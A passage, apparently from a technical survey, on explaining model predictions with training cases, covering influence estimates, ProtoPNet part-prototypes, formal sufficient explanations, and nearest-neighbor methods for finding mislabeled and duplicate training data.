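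Deleting one case at a time can also miss the influence of cases that substitute for each other. If the store held an exact copy of the nearest cat, then with $k = 1$ the answer would change to dog only if both copies were deleted. Neural collapse makes such substitutes common because it puts many cases of a class at almost the same point. A developer may need to delete whole groups of similar cases to see an effect.

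Models that blend a vote with a network's own prediction can fail both tests even when the cases affect the output. In the earlier blend, the model gave cat a probability of about 40% and output dog, but replaying the cases alone gives cat. Deleting the nearest dog raises the blended probability of cat to 48.4%, so the output is still dog, and no other single deletion raises it more.

### What a deleted case leaves behind

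Deleting a case from the store removes its vote but not its effect on training. Deleting the dog at 1.5 changes none of the four answers in the table. But suppose the query shows a dog on a sofa, and this distant case was the only training photograph of a dog on a sofa. Training on it may have kept the network from associating sofas with cats. If the network were retrained without it, the cats at 1.0 and 1.1 might move to 0.55 and 0.58, which would change the three-case vote from dog to cat. The original answer would then have depended on the distant dog, even though that case had no vote.

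Khandelwal and colleagues gave a language model a store of text that the network had not trained on. A passage in that store can change the word the model predicts next, even though it had no effect on how the network learned to compute embeddings.

Retraining covers both routes, but testing each of 60,000 training images separately would take 60,000 training runs. Even that might not be enough, because training usually involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so two networks trained on the same data can differ by more than the effect of a single image. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the effect of retraining from an already trained network.

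### Estimating influence without retraining

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give it as

$$\mathcal{I}(x_i, x) = g(x)^\top H^{-1} g(x_i)$$

Here $g(x_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on training case $i$, and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on the query. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. The formula approximates the effect of giving a case slightly more or less weight in training.

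The training case most similar to a new case may not be the one that most influences the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a house's price as a constant times its size, and learns the constant from three sales by minimizing squared error. For a fourth house of size 1, it predicts about \$135,700. For each sale, the table compares the true effect of retraining without it to the influence estimate.

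| Sale left out | Size | Price | True change in prediction | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | \$200,000 | −\$4,900 | −\$4,600 |
| B | 2 | \$400,000 | −\$25,700 | −\$18,400 |
| C | 3 | \$300,000 | +\$64,300 | +\$23,000 |

House A is the same size as the query, so a retriever would show it first, yet leaving it out changes the output least. House C is the least similar, but leaving it out changes the output most, because it is large and its price doesn't fit the pattern of the other two. The estimates rank the three houses correctly but understate C's effect by almost two thirds, because they assume a slight change in weight and leaving out a house removes a third of the data.

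Two other methods avoid the Hessian. TracIn computes the dot product of the case's gradient and the query's gradient at several checkpoints saved during training, then adds up the results. Representer points split an output into a sum over training cases. In the version that Yan and colleagues compare with their own method, each case's contribution is proportional to the model's error on that case times the dot product of the case's embedding and the query's.

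The same two factors appear in the gradients of an ordinary classifier's last layer. If $h$ is an embedding and $r$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, then

$$g(x)\cdot g(x_i) = (h \cdot h_i)\,(r \cdot r_i)$$

Similarity between embeddings is only one factor in this product. If the network classifies a training case with near certainty, $r_i$ is close to zero, so the case has almost no estimated influence, however close it lies to the query. A typical, easily classified cat is likely to be a near neighbor of other cats, and for the same reason it may have added little to what the network learned from them.

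### Tests on similarity-based explanations

According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of ways to trace a model's output, attribution by retrieval assumes that the training samples most similar to a test example most influenced the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues tested several ways of ranking training examples, including influence functions, on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They checked each method against three minimal requirements rather than retraining models without particular cases. Failing one requirement is a reason to reject a method, but passing all three doesn't establish that its explanations are faithful.

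The model randomization test is the only one of these tests that concerns faithfulness. It ranks the training examples for the same query twice, once with the trained network and once with a network whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the method's ranking depends little on what the network learned. Distances between raw inputs always fail, because they don't involve the network. Comparisons using all the hidden layers also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on some datasets. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed, as did all the gradient methods, but a method that ranked the examples at random would pass too.

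The other two are the class and subclass tests described earlier. Hanawa and colleagues present these as tests of plausibility, arguing that people will distrust a model that justifies the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog. Influence functions retrieved an example of the right class for only 37.2% of queries and one of the right subclass for only 30.9%.

Influence functions and plain dot products of gradients repeatedly selected the same few training examples, regardless of the query's class. These examples had extremely large gradients, and both scores tend to be larger for longer vectors, as the dot product of embeddings does. The influence estimates may still be right, even though the explanations look strange, because a training example can match the query poorly and still have the greatest effect, as House C did.

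Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, which almost always found the right class. For a simple linear classifier they show that this score is the product of two cosines:

$$\cos(g, g_i) = \cos(r, r_i)\,\cos(x, x_i)$$

When two examples have the same label, the cosine of their errors is never negative. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the query and predicts the first. A training example of that class with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an error cosine of 0.96 with the query. One from the second class, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, has a cosine of −0.5. The label therefore accounts for much of the result in the class test. It made no difference in the subclass test, where the cosine of the errors alone did no better than chance.

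Taking the cosine also discards the size of the error on the training example, even though the example's influence depends on it. The method that best met the three requirements therefore works well for finding similar cases that the network processes similarly, but it may not reliably find the cases that changed the network most.

### Comparisons with retrained models

Li and colleagues checked several methods against actual retraining, using a small GPT-2 model and Wikipedia text. They trained models on different subsets of the data and predicted how the outputs would differ by adding up each method's scores for the examples in each subset. The last column gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 would be perfect.

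| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | similarity of embeddings | 0.010 |
| GradDot | dot product of compressed gradients | 0.058 |
| LoRIF | compressed gradients and an approximate Hessian | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC | full gradients and an approximate Hessian | 0.394 |

On this measure, embedding similarity has almost no relationship to the effect of training on the data. But it is much faster to compute. RepSim handled 487 queries in 0.15 seconds, while EK-FAC needed about 20 hours.

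The measure covers whole subsets, so it is weak evidence about the few nearest cases that a user would see. Li and colleagues' second measure is closer to that situation. They trained a model for one more step on the examples that a method ranked highest and recorded how much the probability of the query's text rose. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the increase was 0.14% for embedding similarity and 0.99% for the best version of LoRIF. The nearest cases helped the model produce the text, but LoRIF, a gradient method, found cases that helped about seven times as much.

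They also ran the retraining test on single cases. On a small task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 examples one at a time and compared networks trained from 50 matched random starts. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. Influence estimates are thus much better evidence than similarity, but are still a rough substitute for retraining.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another on seven language models and five tasks. Rankings from gradients correlated negligibly with rankings from separate text-embedding models. In an easier task, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of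 the same kind, such as two that use gradients. Between different kinds, only word overlap and text embeddings got above 65%.

Two rankings that disagree this much can't both be accurate measures of influence. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare them with retraining, so their results don't show which ranking is more accurate. They warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports a preferred claim about the training data.

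Another approach changes the embedding so that similarity tracks influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, which trains a separate encoder to do this. The neighbors it finds are meant to indicate which training examples influenced the output. They would not be the cases that voted in a nearest-neighbor classifier unless the classifier used the same encoder.

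### A network's decision as a sum over cases

The July 2026 preprint by Yan and colleagues asks whether a trained network's decisions can be read as case-based at all. They compare the weighted sum of past payoffs from their regression with case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1995. The theory values an action by its past results, weighted by how relevant each past case is:

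$$U(x, a) = \sum_i \omega_i(x)\, r_i(a), \qquad \omega_i(x) \geq 0$$

The theory doesn't allow negative relevance, which is why Yan and colleagues require that no coefficient be negative.

Their main test of this condition is an electricity bidding task, in which a network chooses a low, medium or high bid. They trained five networks and checked 50 inputs for each, and all 250 inputs failed. One negative coefficient among the 13,432 training cases would have been enough for an input to fail, but on average 44% of the coefficients were negative.

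The failure has a geometric explanation. If the embeddings are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, a case's coefficient is its dot product with the query divided by the number of cases. Any case more than 90 degrees from the query then gets a negative coefficient, and a large dataset usually contains such cases.

The condition may also be too strict to identify case-based behavior. In a separate artificial task, the payoffs came from 20 hidden cases with nonnegative weights, so the process the network learned was case-based. The regression reproduced the true scores with a correlation of 0.996, but no query had all nonnegative coefficients. Failing the condition means that these coefficients can't serve as measures of relevance, but it doesn't rule out another set of weights that could.

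Yan and colleagues also compared the bidding network with an explicit case-based model, which weighted the payoffs of the 50 most similar training cases by their closeness to the input. The two chose the same action for 95.9% of inputs. For the high bid, however, the network's scores and the case-based model's support had a correlation of only 0.112. The choices can match despite this low correlation because a losing action's score can vary widely without changing the choice. The result also supports the earlier doubt about agreement scores for twin systems.

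One of their examples is a clear replay failure. The regression scored the low bid 7.99 higher than the medium bid. The table lists three cases that favor the low bid, adding 0.34, and three that count against it, subtracting 1.05. Someone who added up these six would get −0.70 and expect the medium bid. The other 13,426 cases added 8.70, less than 0.001 each on average, so no short list could have accounted for the decision.

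Deletion also failed to distinguish the listed cases from others. When Yan and colleagues removed the ten cases with the strongest support and refitted the regression, the preferred action's lead hardly shrank, and the effect was not distinguishable from that of removing ten random cases. They recalculated the regression but kept the network's embeddings, so the test falls between deleting cases from the store and fully retraining the model.

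The leading cases can also change while the scores stay almost the same. Halfway through training on the artificial task, the regression already matched the network's scores almost perfectly, but the 30 cases with the largest coefficients had an average overlap of only 0.71 with the final 30, where 1 would mean identical lists.

On the artificial task, their contributions had a correlation of 0.60 with a reference list of case contributions, while simplified versions of influence functions, representer points and TracIn had correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence that their method is better. The researchers themselves defined the reference as similarity times a difference in payoffs, which is nearly the form of their own contributions. As they acknowledge, the other methods estimate something different, the changes associated with training examples. The networks were also small,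 and the researchers constructed the payoffs even for the tasks with real data.

### Faithful by construction

Supporters of retrieval classifiers can argue that their models don't need such tests. Card and colleagues write that the weighted training cases are the complete explanation of a prediction. The arithmetic supports this, because recomputing the output from all the cases and their weights must give exactly the same result, and the effect of deleting a case follows from its weight.

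*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the more limited claim that, in language models that don't predict from the retrieved text, retrieved training examples reflect the model's own representation "by construction" when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the prediction. It describes the relationship as similarity, not causation, and explicitly does not claim that those examples influenced training.

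The objection to calling a retrieval classifier faithful by construction is that only its last step, the vote, is transparent. An opaque network still produces the distances, and the vote doesn't show how.

Both sides are right about different claims, and each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The labels of the stored cases produced the output | Replay with all the cases and weights, or store deletion |
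| The displayed cases are enough to account for the output | Replay with only the displayed cases |
| The similarity depends on what the network learned | Comparison with an untrained network |
| A particular feature makes two cases similar | Changing that feature and searching again |
| Learning from a case led to the output | Retraining without the case |

For a retrieval classifier, comparing store deletion with retraining can also separate a case's effect on the vote from its effect on the embeddings. Deleting the nearest cat from the store lowers the weighted vote for cat from 50.5% to 32.0%. If retraining without that cat gave 20%, the lost vote would account for 18.5 points of the fall and the change in the embeddings for the other 12. A user can calculate only the 18.5 points from the displayed weights.

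## Whole retrieved cases and learned part-prototypes compared

When a classifier retrieves a whole photograph, the user has to guess which part of it resembled the query. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image network that compares parts instead. ProtoPNet might label a bird a red-bellied woodpecker because the bird's head resembles the head in one training photograph and its wing resembles the wing in another. The network learns a limited set of such parts during training and uses the same set for every input, so it doesn't search a store of cases.

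### From part vectors to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with the layers of an ordinary image network, which produce a 7-by-7 grid of patch vectors, as in EMD-Corr. The developer gives every class ten part-prototypes, each a vector of the same length as the patch vectors, so the 200 bird species in CUB have 2,000 part-prototypes in total.

Training has three stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It penalizes wrong labels, pulls at least one patch of each training image toward a prototype of the image's class, and pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. After this stage, a prototype may not match any real patch, so the second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. The third stage adjusts only the weights that connect prototypes to classes.

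To classify a new image, ProtoPNet compares each prototype $p_j$ with all 49 patch vectors $z$ and keeps the score of the best match:

$$a_j = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite. If it is 0.0001, a patch at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, one at 0.01 scores 4.61, and an exact match scores 9.21. The score of class $c$ is then a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

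$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j$$

The weights start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The third stage pushes the negative weights toward zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it has no sparrow parts". In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the head scored 6.50 and the wing 4.39, so with weights of 1 they would add 10.89 to the woodpecker score.

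Replacing the learned prototypes with real patches could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the top class's score is far enough ahead of the others. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary version of the same network to 2.9 points above it, depending on the network. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but also tripled the number of prototypes used for each answer.

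### Differences between the two designs

| | Whole retrieved cases | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| What the user compares | Entire images | One patch at a time |
| Which items can appear | New ones for each input | The same set for every input |
| Items behind a decision | From one case to the whole store | Every prototype with a nonzero weight |
| Vectors to store | One per training image | Ten per class |
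| Training images on display | Potentially all of them | At most one per prototype |
| Adding a new class | Add its cases to the store | Train new prototypes |

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a neighbor classifier explains each input differently, and suggests using typical examples to avoid this. If the set of prototypes is fixed, someone can inspect all of them before the system is used. But an unusual query may have no good match among them. If a young bird looks nothing like the adults of its species, a large store of cases may contain a photograph of another young one, while a set of ten prototypes may show only adults.

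Unlike a twin system's cases, ProtoPNet's prototypes take part in the computation, and the second stage makes each one exactly equal to the vector of a real training patch. However, the pixels shown to the user may not be what that vector represents. To display a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 map of its scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that these rectangles are misleading because the vectors in such networks depend on the entire image. It proposes limiting how much of the image each vector can depend on.

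Even a correctly placed rectangle may not show why two patches match. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that JPEG compression can drastically lower a patch's similarity score even when the patch looks the same to a person. A single patch can also leave it unclear whether color or shape mattered, as can a high BiLRP score. *This Looks Like Those* therefore shows several training patches for each prototype, so the user can look for what the patches have in common.

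Part-prototypes reduce storage more than they reduce searching. Storing a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images takes almost 10 gigabytes. Ten prototypes for each of its 1,000 classes would make 10,000 vectors, which would take about 20 megabytes at 512 numbers each. But the network would have to compare every prototype with 49 patches, or 490,000 comparisons per query. An exact search of the whole-image vectors needs only about 2.4 times as many comparisons, though the vectors are longer, and an approximate search needs far fewer.

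The fixed set also makes privacy easier to protect. If the training images are medical scans, a neighbor display could reveal any patient's scan to any user. A hospital could check 2,000 patches by hand, or ask the patients for permission, much more easily than it could vet a million scans. But the patches still come from real patients, and the same few people's scans appear repeatedly.

Stored cases are easier to update than learned prototypes. *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* adds knowledge by changing the database instead of the network, and reports 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet without adjusting the network after its initial training. If a developer deletes a training image that supplied one of ProtoPNet's prototypes, repeating the second and third training stages would remove the patch, but the network would still have learned from the image.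 When a user objects to a prototype, however, the method in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) avoids retraining by switching to another candidate model that meets the user's requirements.

### When the top prototypes don't guarantee the label

ProtoPNet's explanations name only the prototypes with the highest scores, although many others contribute to the sum. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that the same explanation can fit two images with different labels. They accept an explanation only if every input that fits it receives the same label. Let $v$ be the image, $f(v)$ its patch vectors, $c$ its predicted label and $\phi_E$ the conditions that the explanation $E$ states. The explanation is sufficient if, for every possible input $x$,

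$$\phi_E(f(x), f(v)) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = c$$

The sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied follow the same logic but fix features of the input, whereas Soria and colleagues fix facts about the network's internal vectors, such as a prototype's score.

They give the example of a network with five prototypes that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
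|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image 1, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "royal". For image 2, they are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it predicts "emperor". The royal beak scores 8 in both images, the highest score in each, so "It has a royal beak" fits both images and can't guarantee either label.

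Adding the second-highest score for image 1 is enough to fix the problem. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, then even in the case least favorable to royal, the royal total is 95 and the emperor total is at most 81. The sufficient explanation includes the emperor neck patch, which counts against the answer, because the user needs to know that its score is low.

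Soria and colleagues automated this procedure. Their program adds prototypes in order of score until no permitted combination of the remaining scores can change the label. They trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed when the label was right | Needed when the label was wrong |
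|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | no errors in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Car models | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations were misleading for these models, because ten prototypes were rarely enough. The averages support this better for birds than for cars, where many correct labels may have needed fewer than ten. The test is also very strict, because it allows each unlisted score to take any value up to the lowest listed one, even in combinations that no real photograph would produce. A guarantee can therefore require many more prototypes than contributed substantially to the answer.

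Soria and colleagues also tried to shorten the explanations with geometry. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second, so one known distance limits many unknown ones. On CIFAR-10, this reduced a sufficient explanation for a correct label to an average of 6.6 patch-to-prototype distances. On birds, correct labels needed 671, and wrong ones needed all 98,000. No one would read an explanation that long, but a user might take its length as a sign that the label is wrong.

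### The same objection to a list of neighbors

Whether a list of neighbors guarantees the label depends on the vote. In a plain vote among $k$ cases, the labels of all $k$ are sufficient, and Barceló and colleagues describe the neighbors as the training examples that determine the classification. A partial list can also be enough. If three of the five nearest cases are cats, the other two can't change the answer. But if a method counts 300 votes, a list of ten neighbors doesn't guarantee the label, even if all ten agree.

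A short list of cases from Card and colleagues' weighted average has the same weakness as ProtoPNet's top prototypes. A list that meets their stopping condition is enough to establish the answer only if the user also knows how much weight remains. In the six-case example, cat leads by 0.134 after five cases. If the user knows only that the sixth case is no closer than the fifth, its weight could be as high as 0.298, enough to change the answer to dog. With a million stored cases, a display of the nearest few would need to include the total weight of the rest.

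### Designs in between

Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, keep whole images but use a fixed set of them. Their network divides each class's training images into four clusters and gives a query the class of the nearest cluster average. During training, it updates each average $p$ gradually from the mean $\bar{x}$ of the matching images in the latest batch:

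$$p \leftarrow 0.999\,p + 0.001\,\bar{x}$$

To show users real images, Wang and colleagues replaced each average with its closest training image for the last 10 of 100 passes through the data. On ImageNet, this version was 76.37% accurate, compared with 76.49% for the averages and 76.20% for the same network with an ordinary softmax layer. One image is enough to guarantee the label in this design, provided the user knows it was the nearest of the 4,000. As in Wang and Sabuncu's version with one image per class, that image may not look much like the query.

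Nonparametric part prototypes use a similar update at the patch level. Training moves each part vector toward the patch vectors that most resemble it, rather than adjusting it freely to reduce the error. Each prototype therefore summarizes real patches throughout training, whereas ProtoPNet ties its prototypes back to real patches only in the second stage.

In *This Looks Like It Rather Than That*, Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues combine parts with a neighbor vote by replacing ProtoPNet's final weighted sum with a k-nearest-neighbor classifier. They note that ProtoPNet's training method depends on the weighted sum, which makes it hard to use where new classes may appear. They report that their model, ProtoKNN, is competitive with a leading method on several datasets.

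Other designs start with whole cases and add parts. CHM-Corr uses boxes to mark parts of retrieved neighbors, and *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* highlights parts of cases in twin systems. *This part looks alike this* (2025) uses whole training examples as prototypes and identifies the important parts of both the prototype and the input. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* presents whole-image prototypes and part-prototypes side by side.

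### What each side does best, and the missing comparison

The best argument for part-prototypes is that each match is specific enough for a user to question. If the match is supposed to be between two wings but the rectangle is on a branch, something is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes usually represented background, and they could remove such prototypes automatically.

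Whole cases are better than part-prototypes when context matters. A retrieved patient comes with a diagnosis, a history and perhaps a known outcome, while a patch of a scan has no diagnosis of its own. A whole image also shows how its parts fit together. ProtoPNet keeps only each prototype's best score, wherever in the image it occurs, so its formula doesn't account for where a bird's head is relative to its wing.

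Few studies directly compare whole retrieved cases with learned part-prototypes. Wang and colleagues compared their 4,000 averages with a nearest-neighbor network that stores all 1.2 million ImageNet images. After the same length of training, accuracy was 76.64% with the averages and 76.57% with the full store, but both designs use whole images. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020) compares whole-image prototypes with ProtoPNet's patches, but its whole images are also a fixed set.

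On bird photographs, three combined ProtoPNets scored 84.8% and EMD-Corr scored 85.0%. These figures don't show that the two approaches are equally accurate, because they come from different networks and Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to the bird. No study seems to have had people judge the same predictions with either retrieved whole images or learned part-prototypes. Nguyen and colleagues' test of CHM-Corr with and without boxes comes closest, but users saw whole retrieved images in both conditions, and the program chose the boxed patches anew for each query.

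## Finding mislabeled, duplicate and misleading training data

A developer can also run a neighbor search with a stored case as the query. If most of the neighbors have a different label, the case's own label may be wrong. If another case lies at almost zero distance, the two are probably copies. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) traces the label check to a 1972 paper by Wilson, who threw away training examples that were inconsistent with their three nearest neighbors. The neighbors don't have to explain any output for this use, because a person can check a suspect label by looking at the photograph.

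### Five photographs

Suppose each of five photographs has a one-number embedding, and a program flags a photograph's label if at least two of its three nearest neighbors have a different label.

| Embedding | Label | Labels of the three nearest | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat | cat, dog, cat | no |
| 0.1 | cat | cat, dog, cat | no |
| 0.3 | dog | cat, cat, cat | yes |
| 0.6 | cat | dog, cat, cat | no |
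| 1.0 | cat | cat, dog, cat | no |

If all five photographs show cats, the program has found the only error. But if they all show poodles and an annotator mislabeled four of them as cats, the program has flagged the only correct label and missed four errors. The program can't distinguish these cases because the embeddings and labels are the same in both.

Duplicates can also make this check fail. Two more copies of the photograph at 0.3, also labeled "dog", would reverse all five decisions. Each of the three identical photographs would have two "dog" labels among its three nearest cases and would pass. Each of the other four photographs would have at least two of the copies among its three nearest cases and would be flagged. It therefore makes sense to look for duplicates first.

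In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) gave 20% of the MNIST training digits wrong labels. A network trained on the data still reached about 100% accuracy when the errors were scattered at random, but only about 80% when they were concentrated in groups of similar digits.

A neighbor vote behaves in the same way. If a share $\gamma$ of the cases get a random label from $L$ classes, and all of a query's neighbors truly belong to one class, the expected share with the correct label is

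$$1 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

With 20% noise and ten digits, the correct digit gets 82% of the labels and each wrong digit gets only 2%, so a wrong digit almost never wins the vote. When the errors are concentrated, a query's neighbors are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and accuracy is about $1 - \gamma$.

Bahri and colleagues proved a related result for two classes. The number of neighbors, $k$, must be large enough to average out chance but stay below a limit proportional to $S^D n$, where $n$ is the number of correctly labeled cases, $D$ the number of dimensions and $S$ the smallest distance between two wrongly labeled cases. In ten dimensions, halving $S$ can cut this limit to about a thousandth, and if the errors are close enough together, no $k$ meets both conditions. In their experiments, the vote worked well when errors were random, but it did worse than some rival methods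 on CIFAR-10 when the errors followed a fixed pattern, as when annotators keep confusing the same two classes.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, the vote differs from any label that isn't the most probable one for its input. A correctly labeled image of a dog that looks like most cats will therefore also be flagged.

### Wrong labels in digits and sentences

Papernot and McDaniel compared test images with stored training images and looked for cases where the neighbor vote gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. They found a handwritten 4 labeled as a 9 and a house number 5 labeled as a 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer had probably changed from a 5 to a 0. They found no mislabeled traffic signs. They show some of the images but don't say how many the search returned, so its precision (the share of flags that are real errors) and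 recall (the share of errors that it flags) are unknown.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, tested how well nearest neighbors identify mislabeled text. They took 1,666 sentence pairs from SNLI, deliberately mislabeled 10% of them, and trained BERT, a language model, on them. For each pair in a separate set, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training pair. If the two differed, they marked the training pair as suspect. Precision was 0.84 and recall 0.73, which works out to about 145 suspect pairs, of which about 120 were mislabeled. Ranking the training pairs by how badly BERT fitted them would have required checking about 65% of the data, or nearly 1,100 pairs, to find as many errors.

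The planted errors were presumably scattered, which makes them easier to find with a neighbor search. The method can also catch a mislabeled pair only if it is the nearest neighbor of some other input, and in many embeddings a large share of cases never appear as neighbors.

### Embeddings that never saw the labels

A network trained on wrong labels can memorize them. If it learns that a dog is a "cat", it may place that dog's embedding among those of cats, whose labels will then match the mistake. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) avoids this with SimiFeat, which takes its embeddings from a network that was not trained on the labels being checked. SimiFeat takes a vote among the labels of each image's ten nearest neighbors, repeats this on 21 randomly altered versions of the images, and flags a label if the vote contradicts it in more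 than half of the rounds.

A second version of SimiFeat estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and flags that many, starting with the lowest scores. If $v_c$ is the share of neighbors labeled $c$, an image with recorded label $j$ gets the score

$$\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_c v_c^2}}$$

Suppose an image labeled "dog" has neighbors that are 60% cat and 40% dog, and an image labeled "cat" has neighbors that are 34% cat, 33% dog and 33% horse. Ranking by $v_j$ alone would make the second image more suspicious (0.34 against 0.40), even though its label is the most common among its neighbors. The formula gives 0.55 to the first image and 0.59 to the second, so the first, whose label is in the minority, ranks as more suspicious.

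Zhu and colleagues tested SimiFeat on labels from paid online workers, who had mislabeled about 16% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. In the first two columns, the rival methods trained a network on the faulty labels, while SimiFeat used the same type of network trained without labels. In the last two columns, every method used the same CLIP embeddings.

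| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 55.9 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| TracIn | 55.0 | 61.8 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Deep k-NN (Bahri and colleagues) | 56.2 | 57.4 | 83.0 | 72.3 |
| SimiFeat, vote | 82.3 | 73.2 | 87.4 | 76.3 |
| SimiFeat, ranking | 83.3 | 74.7 | 87.5 | 79.2 |

SimiFeat's lead shrinks considerably when the methods use the same embeddings, and TracIn matches it on CIFAR-100. Much of the advantage therefore came from better embeddings. On CIFAR-10, the ranking version's score fell to 60.0 with a network trained on CIFAR-100 images without labels. It rose to 98.4 with a network trained on CIFAR-10's correct labels, but a developer who had those labels wouldn't need to search for errors. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), which builds on SimiFeat, also describes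 the method as sensitive to the choice of network and distance.

### Ranking suspects and copies

SelfClean, which Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, trains a network without labels on the very dataset it is to check. To find duplicates, it lists all pairs of images from the closest to the farthest. To find wrong labels, it compares each image's distance to the nearest case with the same label, $d_{\text{same}}$, with its distance to the nearest case with a different one, $d_{\text{diff}}$:

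$$s = \frac{d_{\text{diff}}^2}{d_{\text{same}}^2 + d_{\text{diff}}^2}$$

A low score suggests that a photograph may be mislabeled. If the next photograph labeled "dog" is 5 units away, the five photographs above score 0.90, 0.80, 0.002, 0.36 and 0.75. The one at 0.3 again stands out, whether its label is the only wrong one or the only correct one. The one at 0.6 scores fairly low only because of its neighbor's label.

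Gröger and colleagues tested the label ranking on 5,440 ImageNet images that people had already checked. Its average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) was 8.4%, compared with 4.3% for the best competing method. On a collection of food photographs, the figures were 47.8% and 30.7%. A reviewer using the ranking to find most of the ImageNet errors would still look mainly at correct labels.

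Duplicates make up an even smaller share of the candidates, because 5,000 images form about 12.5 million pairs. In one test, Gröger and colleagues added rotated, resized and blurred copies to a set of X-rays. A true pair of copies ranked above a random pair 98.5% of the time, yet average precision was only 0.4%. They suggest this is because X-rays are highly standardized and the set already contained problems of its own. Two patients' scans may look as similar as two versions of one scan, in which case a very small distance doesn't prove duplication.

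Many datasets contain duplicates. Gröger and colleagues estimate that near duplicates make up 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k and 5.4% of ISIC-2019, both collections of skin images. Duplicates are especially harmful when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, because a nearest-neighbor classifier can find the training copy and repeat its label. When the researchers removed problem images from the Fitzpatrick17k test set, the F1 score fell by 4.1 points for a nearest-neighbor classifier and by 0.6 points for a linear classifier. On ImageNet, both scores fell by 0.4 points.

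### What a reviewer gets for a fixed amount of work

Confident learning is the best-known alternative to neighbor-based methods. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) explains that it sets a threshold for each class, using a network's predicted probabilities for examples outside its training data. An example counts as a likely error if its predicted probability for a class other than its own label passes that class's threshold.

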